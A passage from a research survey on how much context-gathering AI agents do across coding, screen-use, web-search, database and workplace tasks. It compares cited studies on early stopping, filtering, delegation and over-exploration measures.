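| Ministral-3-8B, SWE-QA-Pro | 14.7 / 35.8 | 12.9 / 34.8 | 23.7 / 35.1 | 19.1 / 36.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SWE-QA | 14.7 / 46.3 | 13.1 / 46.0 | 22.4 / 51.8 | 18.4 / 53.8 |

Training on the models' own runs cut calls by 11% to 33%, and scores stayed within about one point. Choi and colleagues conclude that the dropped calls were unnecessary. That is probably true of most of them, but the training also showed each model its best-scoring answers. If this taught the models to write better answers, the improvement could have hidden a small loss from reading less.

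The results from expert runs are more mixed. Models trained on full expert runs made more calls than before because they copied the expert's unnecessary reading. JET cut their calls by 18% to 28%, but it also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on SWE-QA from 52.8 to 47.5, keeping only about two thirds of the gain from training. Lower marks for completeness and reasoning account for 70% of that loss. The model apparently left out things it would have found by reading on, so some of the calls it skipped would have been useful.

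Ministral scored higher when trained with JET than when trained on the full expert runs. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the step limit. After training on the full runs, Ministral reached the limit on about 40% of questions, and on 6% to 7% it gave no valid answer even when forced to. But a version trained on the shortened runs without the added message scored slightly higher than the JET version, at 37.0 and 54.2, and made about 26 calls per question. So long searches don't necessarily lower the score, as long as the model still answers.

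### Budgets, outside judges and fixed cut-offs

Simpler ways to limit gathering worked less well. One stated a budget of 29 tool calls in the prompt and showed how many remained after each call. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B made 44% more calls on SWE-QA-Pro and 31% more on SWE-QA, and scored slightly lower. The prompt recommended exploring broadly while most of the budget was left, and the model did so. Ministral's number of calls hardly changed.

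Showing agents how much of their budget they have used can still help them finish in time. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) set a hard limit of 120 commands. Agents tended to spend all 120 exploring and submit nothing until they were shown how many they had used.

Choi and colleagues also had an outside judge, the model GPT-6 Luna, read the collected context after every step and force an answer once it considered the context sufficient. For Qwen3-8B trained on full expert runs, this cut calls by about half, while scores fell from 37.1 to 34.5 on SWE-QA-Pro and from 52.8 to 48.4 on SWE-QA. On SWE-QA, the judge led to a higher score than JET, with a third fewer calls. But the judge adds a model call at every step. With the untrained Qwen3-8B on SWE-QA-Pro, it raised the cost of 1,000 questions from $19 to $29, even though the agent itself did less.

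The last alternative was to cut every training run at the same fraction of its length instead of at i*.

| Where training runs end | Qwen3-8B: calls / score | Ministral-3-8B: calls / score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1 / 30.9 | 14.7 / 35.8 |
| Halfway | 15.9 / 29.7 | 6.8 / 29.7 |
| Two thirds of the way | 20.9 / 30.9 | 8.9 / 32.0 |
| At i* | 12.2 / 30.8 | 12.9 / 34.8 |

Ministral learned to stop much sooner but lost four to six points. Qwen3-8B saved little with the halfway cut and made more calls than before with the later one. Cutting at a fixed fraction fails because the point at which the agent has enough context differs from question to question. Some runs end before the agent has opened the file that matters, while others still include many unnecessary calls. For the same reason, no single number of steps or share of work spent gathering context can mark where over-exploration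 begins.

These experiments used two small models in one scaffold, with one training run per setting. Overlooking one file also does less harm when answering a question than when fixing code, because the answer loses only a few points, while the fix can fail the tests and get no credit.

### Stopping earlier in repair tasks

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, did something similar for repairs. They recovered the code as it stood after each command in about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran the hidden tests on the different versions. This shows when a fix became correct and how much work the agent did afterwards.

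In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B got a passing result from the project's tests in 60% of its runs. It then ran 18 more commands on average, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it submitted the fix it already had when the tests passed. The extra commands were mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup, so little of this extra work was context gathering.

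The method also can't detect unnecessary reading before the first edit. Choi and colleagues could ask for an answer at any time, but a recorded repair run contains nothing to test until the agent has changed some code. To learn whether the agent could have written the same fix after half the reading, researchers would have to interrupt it and make it write one.

With perfect hindsight, Qwen3.6-27B's runs could have cost 75% less. About half of that saving would come from stopping as soon as the fix was correct, and the other half from giving up at once on runs that never succeeded. An agent can't do either reliably because it can't see the hidden tests. It can, however, submit once the same fix has passed the agent's own tests twice. On new runs, this rule saved 23% and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 point, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points.

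Asking the model whether to stop worked less well than imposing a rule. When its tests first passed, the researchers asked it whether to submit, and it chose to in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the fix was already correct. Training again worked better. After training on runs that ended where the rule would have stopped them, the model saved 30% by itself, with a resolve rate 1.2 points lower.

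A cap on the number of steps is cruder, because it also cuts off agents still looking for the bug. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cap proposed in *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025). The limit started at the 25th percentile of run lengths on other tasks and was extended once, to the median, if the agent hadn't finished. Costs fell by 41%, but the resolve rate fell by 10.7 percentage points.

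EET gives the agent a summary of how it solved a similar task before. After each edit or test, the model rates its confidence in the fix, and the run ends if the rating is high enough. In mini-SWE-agent, this saved 19% with no loss in the resolve rate. When Guo and colleagues removed the summaries from another scaffold, Trae Agent, but still let it stop early, its resolve rate was 10.4 points lower than with the full method.

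Runs that hit a step limit could often succeed with a higher one. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a limit of 60 steps cut off 112 runs by the model Kimi K3. With a limit of 120, 108 of them succeeded. Most of the runs cut off at 60 steps had sparse task descriptions, which left the agent more to find out for itself. The experiment used only five tasks, all of which the model usually solved, so on harder tasks, more of the runs that hit a limit might fail even with extra steps.

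Researchers can also try to make each step more useful. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) used a trained model to score possible next actions and pick the best one. Runs shortened from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but the agent solved 51 of 100 tasks instead of 57 and cost almost twice as much. The six-task difference could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that the agent's original, longer runs were wasteful.

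### A fixed search procedure

Agentless, a 2024 design, narrows a bug's location from file to function to line and doesn't let the model decide when to stop searching. This keeps the model from wandering through the codebase but also prevents it from following a clue that turns up later. Guo and colleagues ran Agentless and mini-SWE-agent with the same two models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Model calls per task | Total cost |
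|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Agentless | 33.2% | 9.0 | $13.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | mini-SWE-agent | 55.6% | 14.5 | $16.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agentless | 42.6% | 9.0 | $11.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 66.4% | 67.8 | $52.20 |

Both models' solve rates were over 20 points higher when they could choose their own actions than when they followed a procedure that makes over-exploration impossible. The freedom cost only 17% more with GPT-5-mini, but almost five times as much with DeepSeek-V3.2. Free exploration explains only part of the improvement, because mini-SWE-agent also lets the model run code and revise its fix.

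### Gathering less and keeping less

Other methods let the agent read freely but later remove text from its prompt. This reduces how much old material is resent, but the agent may take just as many steps.

*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind called AgentDiet. Two steps after a long tool call, a cheaper model rewrites the call and its result without the parts that look useless, repeated or out of date. In one run, the agent's test output listed every passing test and one failure. AgentDiet kept the failure and replaced the list of passing tests with a short note, shrinking the step from 1,995 tokens to 259.

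Xiao and colleagues tested two models on two benchmarks. Input tokens fell by 40% to 60%, and total cost, including the cost of the cheaper model, fell by 21% to 36%. Solve rates changed by between −1 and +2 points. The number of steps barely changed in three of the four settings, but it fell from 57 to 44 in the fourth, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks in seven programming languages.

The agents evidently didn't need the removed text later in the run. They may still have needed to read it earlier, since a file that only served to rule something out is also of little use afterwards.

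Removing too much context can make an agent gather more. In a trial on 100 tasks, Xiao and colleagues deleted the long steps instead of condensing them. The average run grew from 39.7 to 45.4 steps, and the agent solved 58 tasks instead of 65. The researchers attribute the longer runs to the agent fetching lost information again. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* similarly warns that overly short tool responses can lead to additional calls.

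Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, filter text before the agent sees it. When the agent opens or searches a file, it can add a question, for example about how the program handles authentication. A small model then passes on only the lines that seem relevant. On SWE-bench Verified this did shorten the runs:

| Model | Steps without filter | Steps with filter | Change in tokens | Solved without filter | Solved with filter |
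|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0 | 41.7 | −23% | 353 of 500 | 360 of 500 |
| GLM-4.6 | 49.3 | 36.6 | −38% | 277 of 500 | 283 of 500 |

The small gains in solved tasks could be due to chance, but there is no sign that agents solved fewer. Wang and colleagues think that agents found the right place faster and reread less. But the effect depends on the model and the task. On questions about code, GLM-4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps with the filter because it opened more files before answering.

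The results also depend on what the filter removes. On a sample of 50 tasks, the agent solved 62% without any filter and 64% with SWE-Pruner. With four other ways of shortening the text, it also took fewer steps but solved only 50% to 56%. Because the sample is small, that is only three to seven fewer tasks than with SWE-Pruner or no filter.

In the 600 runs analyzed in *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The median tool result was about 120 to 290 tokens long, depending on the agent, so there was often little to trim. Part of the 84% follows from arithmetic, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. The paper also didn't test whether agents could skip steps and still succeed.

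### Handing the search to another model

An agent can also leave the searching to a sub-agent. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes a sub-agent that has its own context window, runs the searches, reads the raw output and returns only a condensed result. *ChainSWE* (2026) uses a narrower version, in which a helper reads one file and picks out the line ranges that answer the main agent's query.

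Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested delegation on repair tasks and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. A relay between Claude Code and the models sent the main agent's calls to GPT-6.1 Sol, an expensive model, and its sub-agents' calls to a small model. They instructed GPT-6.1 Sol to delegate investigation and testing, write the code itself, and check any reported fact that its fix depended on. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the small model.

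| Benchmark | Solved alone | Solved with helper | Calls alone | Main model's calls with helper | Helper's calls | Main model's cost, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 32.4 | 12.7 | 32.7 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 63 of 75 | 63 of 75 | 61.2 | 19.9 | 42.7 | 37% |
| DeepSWE | 29 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 176.1 | 46.6 | 82.0 | 33% |

The two models together made more calls on SWE-bench Verified than GPT-6.1 Sol had made alone (45 instead of 32), about as many on SWE-bench Pro, and fewer on DeepSWE. About three fifths of the saving on DeepSWE came from the instruction and two fifths from the cheaper helper. The instruction alone, with GPT-6.1 Sol also running the sub-agents, cut the cost to 60% of what it had been. With the small helper, GPT-6.1 Sol still read code about as often as before, but it largely stopped running tests, keeping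 a task list and exchanging messages with its sub-agents. Delegation also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 to 38 minutes.

Even a much weaker helper was good enough to gather context. MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks by itself, but GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30 of 50 tasks with it as a helper. Without the instruction about what to delegate, the pair solved only 22. Claude Opus 5.5 gained less from a helper, with its cost falling only to 69% of what it was without one. It already took far fewer steps than GPT-6.1 Sol, and it delegated mainly before its first edit, to learn about the code.

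Models differ greatly in how often they choose to delegate. On questions about codebases in *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 started a sub-agent in at least 96% of runs in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did so in about 1% of runs or fewer in Gemini CLI, which offers a similar tool. If a log covers only the main agent, the context-gathering share leaves out its sub-agents' searches and reads, so an agent that delegates can appear to gather very little.

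## Computer-use, web-search and database agents

A coding agent usually reads a file with one command and changes it with another, so a parser can tell gathering from changing. Actions are harder to sort this way for a computer-use agent, which uses the mouse and keyboard to work with what it sees on the screen. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a method for generating training data for such agents, lists all the actions its agent can take: move the mouse, click in four ways, drag, scroll, type, press keys, wait, and end the task. The list has no action for reading or looking. The agent doesn't need one if the scaffold sends the model a new screenshot after every action, as is common.

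### Looking and acting on a screen

The log below is invented. A user asks an agent to make the week start on Monday in a calendar program.

| Step | Action | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click the menu button | A menu that includes "Settings" |
| 2 | Click "Settings" | A page of general settings |
| 3 | Scroll down | Language and time zone, but nothing about weeks |
| 4 | Click the "View" tab | "Week starts on: Sunday" |
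| 5 | Click "Sunday" | A list of days |
| 6 | Click "Monday" | "Week starts on: Monday" |
| 7 | Click "Save" | The calendar, with Monday first |

A person who knew the program would have skipped only step 3. If only that step counts as gathering context, the share is 1/7, or 14%. But steps 1 to 5 each showed the agent something new and left the calendar's settings unchanged. If all five count, the share is 5/7, or 71%.

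Counting screenshots as context gathering doesn't help, because the share would be close to 50% whatever the agent did. A run of n actions has n + 1 screenshots, one before the first action and one after each action, so the share would always be (n + 1) / (2n + 1). For this run, which has eight screenshots, it would be 8/15, or 53%. A count of actions also leaves out checking, because the last screenshot confirms the change without a separate action, whereas a coding agent would have run a test.

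A recorded click doesn't show its purpose either. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that ticking a box can filter a list of products or fill in a form. The paper's program, MAP, therefore labels actions at four levels: the input, its immediate effect on the interface, the method it belongs to (such as searching or editing), and the overall goal. A language model chooses the method from a fixed list of 14.

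MAP's method labels matched human ones for 79.5% of actions on average. In 93.4% of the 136 errors the researchers inspected, MAP and the human placed the boundary between two methods differently. For example, if someone opens the "Save As" window and picks another file format, the first click could belong to opening the window or to converting the file.

On 30 tasks, opening something made up 36.8% of the agent's methods and 38.4% of sighted people's. Opening a menu or file can be a way to look, to act or both, so a context-gathering share based on these labels would depend heavily on how the analyst classified opening.

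Logs show an agent's looking more clearly when looking takes more actions. The same data include an agent that used a screen reader, software that reads out one element of the interface at a time. It took 3.0 times as many actions as the ordinary agent, and 16.7% of them had no recorded effect on the interface, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary agent. By these averages, actions with no recorded effect account for about a fifth of the additional actions. Many of the other additional actions probably moved through the interface element by element, as most of blind users' actions did.

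### Measurements on screen agents

None of the analyses of screen agents covered here reports what share of the work goes to gathering context. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) comes closest. Its 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 labelled what the agents were doing in five-step stretches, and people checked the labels.

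| Activity | Share of the five-step stretches |
|---|---|
| Finding things on the screen ("visual grounding") | 15.5% |
| Working out how a tool behaves | 13.8% |
| Extracting information | 12.8% |
| Carrying out the task | 10.1% |
| Verifying | 9.8% |

The paper concludes that agents spend most of their budget understanding the task, but the first three rows add up to only 42.1% of actions. Of the three, only extracting information is clearly context gathering. Locating a button can be part of clicking it, and working out how a tool behaves is partly reasoning, which a count of actions leaves out.

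The agents also did much of their work outside the graphical interface. Terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, files and other programmatic methods, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. A parser could separate reading from writing in this part of the work, as it does for coding agents.

Another approach is to compare agents with people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the fewest steps a person needs for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, an earlier benchmark of mostly short tasks in programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome. It also groups actions that a person could do from the same screenshot, such as clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter, so the number of groups estimates how many times someone has to look at the screen. Spreadsheet tasks needed an average of 13.2 actions but only 4.5 looks. Chrome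 tasks, where a click often loads a new page, needed 5.8 actions and 4.3 looks.

Abhyankar and colleagues report that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures aren't direct comparisons of step counts. They come from dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score:

score = average of (r × h / a) × (1 − f / S)

For each task, r is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, h is the number of steps a person needed, and a is the number the agent took. The last part is a penalty for long failures, where f is the average length of failed runs and S is the step limit. The best agent solved 41.4% of tasks. It scored 15.6% when the person's steps were counted as single actions and 9.6% when they were counted as groups of actions. Dividing the success rate by these scores gives 2.7 and 4.3.

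The penalty for failed runs makes agents look less efficient on solved tasks than they were. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks, always in exactly twice the human number of steps, and its failed runs average 20 of the 50 permitted steps. Taking twice the steps halves the 40% to 20%, and the penalty multiplies that by 0.6, for a score of 12%. Dividing 40 by 12 gives 3.3, but the agent took only twice as many steps as a person.

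The human counts also leave out steps spent finding things, because the annotators took many of their steps from forum answers that explained how to do the task. Their list for the calendar example would therefore omit step 3, which a newcomer, human or agent, might need.

Not all of the extra steps went to gathering context. One agent, GTA1, failed to set Bing as Chrome's default search engine and wasted 72 of its 100 steps in loops. In the longest loop, it correctly planned to click the list of search engines but kept clicking near the browser's tabs. These agents date from 2025, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that above-human scores have been reported for several newer models on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the benchmark.

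Letting agents take several actions each time they look seems to work, at least for strong models. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 took 190.5 steps per task, each a round of looking and deciding, when it could make one tool call per step. When it could make several, it took about half as many steps (103), though it made more than twice as many calls (481.8). It completed 20.6% of tasks with several calls per step and 18.5% with one, a difference of about two tasks that could be chance.

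*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each step made progress on a subgoal.

| Model | Steps that made progress | Scrolling steps that made progress | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 93.8% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
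| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.7% | 66.6% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

Scrolling is the closest a screen agent comes to only gathering context, and the judge counted most of it as progress, so the remaining steps don't measure how much gathering the agent did. They also don't capture all the waste, because the percentages leave out steps that served no subgoal. In one run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 consecutive steps that were irrelevant to the goal.

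The last column covers subgoals that couldn't be achieved, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. An agent that has opened three of five submenus can't tell whether the option is missing or in one of the other two. Wang and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity is one reason the judge often disagreed with human annotators about what was possible. Opening the last two submenus is sensible, but it's hard to explain the 80.7 steps MiniMax M3 spent on each impossible subgoal this way.

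### Web search

Everything that web-search agents do before answering a question gathers context, so context gathering makes up close to 100% of their work in both good and bad runs. Instead of measuring that share, researchers can check which searches found something useful.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, did this with six open models on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. This benchmark replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked an average of 6.1 documents per question as evidence, including 2.9 "gold" documents from which a reader could derive the answer. Each search returned excerpts from five documents, and the agents could also open a document in full.

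Liu, Zhu and colleagues divided each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents opened before the next. An episode is productive if it turns up evidence that the run hadn't found before. The episodes after the last productive one form the tail:

tail = M − k*

Here M is the number of episodes and k* is the last productive one. If a run of 20 episodes finds new evidence in episodes 1, 2 and 6, then k* is 6, the tail is 14 episodes long, and 17 of the 20 episodes (85%) find no new evidence.

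Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence. The median k* was between 3 and 9, and the median tail ranged from 1 episode for GLM 5.1 to 19 for gpt-oss-120b. More searching didn't go with better results:

| Agent | Correct answers | Median searches | Gold documents found | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% | 16.5% |
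| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% | 12.8% |

The tail was 3.0 to 6.1 times longer in incorrect runs than in correct ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues think that failing to find the answer led to the long searches, rather than the reverse. They call the long tail "rational continuation under failed retrieval", since an agent that still lacks the answer has good reason to continue. In 48% to 64% of incorrect runs, the agent never found a gold document. Those runs don't fit the definition of over-exploration, because the agent never had what it needed.

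Comparing agents on the same question supports this reading. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. Better queries might have helped the second group, but stopping sooner wouldn't have. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, repeated nearly identical queries more often than the others.

Over-exploration is more plausible after an agent has found a gold document. From then on, 57.9% to 74.0% of episodes added no new evidence. Agents may have used some of the searches in those episodes to check the answer or rule out alternatives, and one gold document isn't always enough, so this range is still an upper limit on waste.

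Long searches can also stop an agent from answering. Search excerpts took up 85% of Tongyi DeepResearch's context, and it gave no answer in 38.0% of its runs, mostly because its context window filled up. The published error rates imply that it had already found a gold document in about two fifths of the unanswered runs. Some of these might have succeeded if the agent had stopped searching in time, though their questions were harder than average.

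Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 episodes would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. They based this on when successful runs first found a gold document, and didn't test it by stopping runs early. The experiments with questions about code did test early stopping, by forcing agents to answer after every step. An agent stopped at episode 20 might not yet have connected the evidence, so the limit could lose more correct answers than estimated.

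The main pattern also appeared on the open web, where four of the agents attempted 200 questions. GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% correctly with about 65 calls per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 61.5% with 81. Nobody has marked which web pages are relevant to these questions, so a language model judged whether each search found something useful.

### Databases

The context a task needs is easiest to count when an agent turns a question into a database query, because a query in SQL, the standard language for this, must name every table it uses. If the correct query combines `customers` and `orders`, the agent needs to know the columns of those two tables. An agent that also looks up `payments` makes three look-ups, 50% more than needed.

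Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan (2026), in *Sophrosyne*, used this count on 157 queries with GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents could list all table names but had to look up each table's columns separately, as is required by most of the commercial database services in the paper's survey. Agents made up to 65% more look-ups than needed. Raising reasoning effort from the default to the highest setting hardly changed this, whereas higher effort made coding agents gather much more, possibly because a database has a limited number of tables to look up and a codebase has far more to read.

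The measure compares only the number of look-ups, so an agent that looked up two wrong tables instead of the two right ones would appear to have explored exactly enough. Like a reference context for code, it also counts as unnecessary anything the agent opened only to rule out.

To reduce the excess, when the agent asks for table names, Sophrosyne adds a list of probably irrelevant tables to the response. In a second version, the researchers derived this list from the correct query, so it was always right.

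| Model | Correct, no list | Correct, estimated list | Correct, perfect list | Change in input tokens, estimated list | Change in input tokens, perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.6% | 39.5% | 41.4% | −1% | −13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 34.4% | 37.6% | −2% | −20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.4% | 42.7% | 45.9% | −8% | −23% |

The estimated list cut excess look-ups for all three models, and accuracy rose slightly each time. Jivrajani and colleagues conclude that over-exploration had led agents to include irrelevant tables in their queries. Each model gained only two to six correct queries, so each gain could be chance, though all three models improved. The list also reveals part of the solution, and an agent told which tables to ignore might write a better query even if it looked up just as many tables. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from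 reading less and how much from the hint.

With a perfect list of the relevant tables, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no excess look-ups, which suggests that it had made them because it couldn't identify the relevant tables. Some models still looked up tables they had been told were irrelevant, so lack of information can't fully explain their excess look-ups.

### Repeated look-ups across workplace tools

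A repeated look-up is easier to detect than an unneeded one, because the earlier look-up is in the same log. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 47 invented workplace histories spread over the chat program Slack, the task tracker Linear and a code repository. The agents answered an average of 3.2 questions about each history, one after another, so they could reuse what they had found for earlier questions. A language model marked a tool call as redundant if an earlier call had already covered the same information.

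| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant tool calls | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Average tool calls | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Correctness | 60.1% | 14.4% |

One GPT-5 agent opened the same Linear ticket in its 8th and 25th calls, and another agent read the same file in its 9th and 17th. Memory tools, which let agents store and find information, didn't reduce this repetition. Redundancy rose by less than one percentage point, to 21.4% for GPT-5 and about 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Deshpande and colleagues call the increase clear. The two models made similar numbers of calls with similar redundancy, so neither figure explains why GPT-5 was four times as accurate.

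Agents sometimes have good reason to repeat a read. Some read the last 50 messages in a channel and then the last 100, which Deshpande and colleagues consider reasonable unless the increases are very small. In a real workplace, a second read may also show something new. In ten *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, emails or chat messages that change the requirements can arrive during the run, and an agent that never rechecks its messages will miss them.

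### Where need can be counted

| Kind of agent | Standard for what was needed | How researchers set it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Tables in the correct query | Read directly from the query | Tables opened to rule them out |
| Web search, fixed collection | Documents marked as evidence | People judged the documents | Searches that ruled out wrong answers |
| Coding | Reference context | People traced a known fix, or researchers compared successful runs | Code read to rule out other causes or side effects |
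| Screen | Fewest steps to complete the task | People followed a known solution | Finding the right menu or setting |
| Workplace tools | None, only repeats counted | A model compared tool calls | Unneeded look-ups made only once |

The database count is the only one that doesn't require a human or model to judge relevance, because the finished query lists the tables it uses. A finished code fix doesn't show which functions someone had to understand before writing it, and a changed calendar setting doesn't show which menus the user had to open to find it. The database count still depends on which correct query the researchers use, since two queries can get the same answer from different tables.
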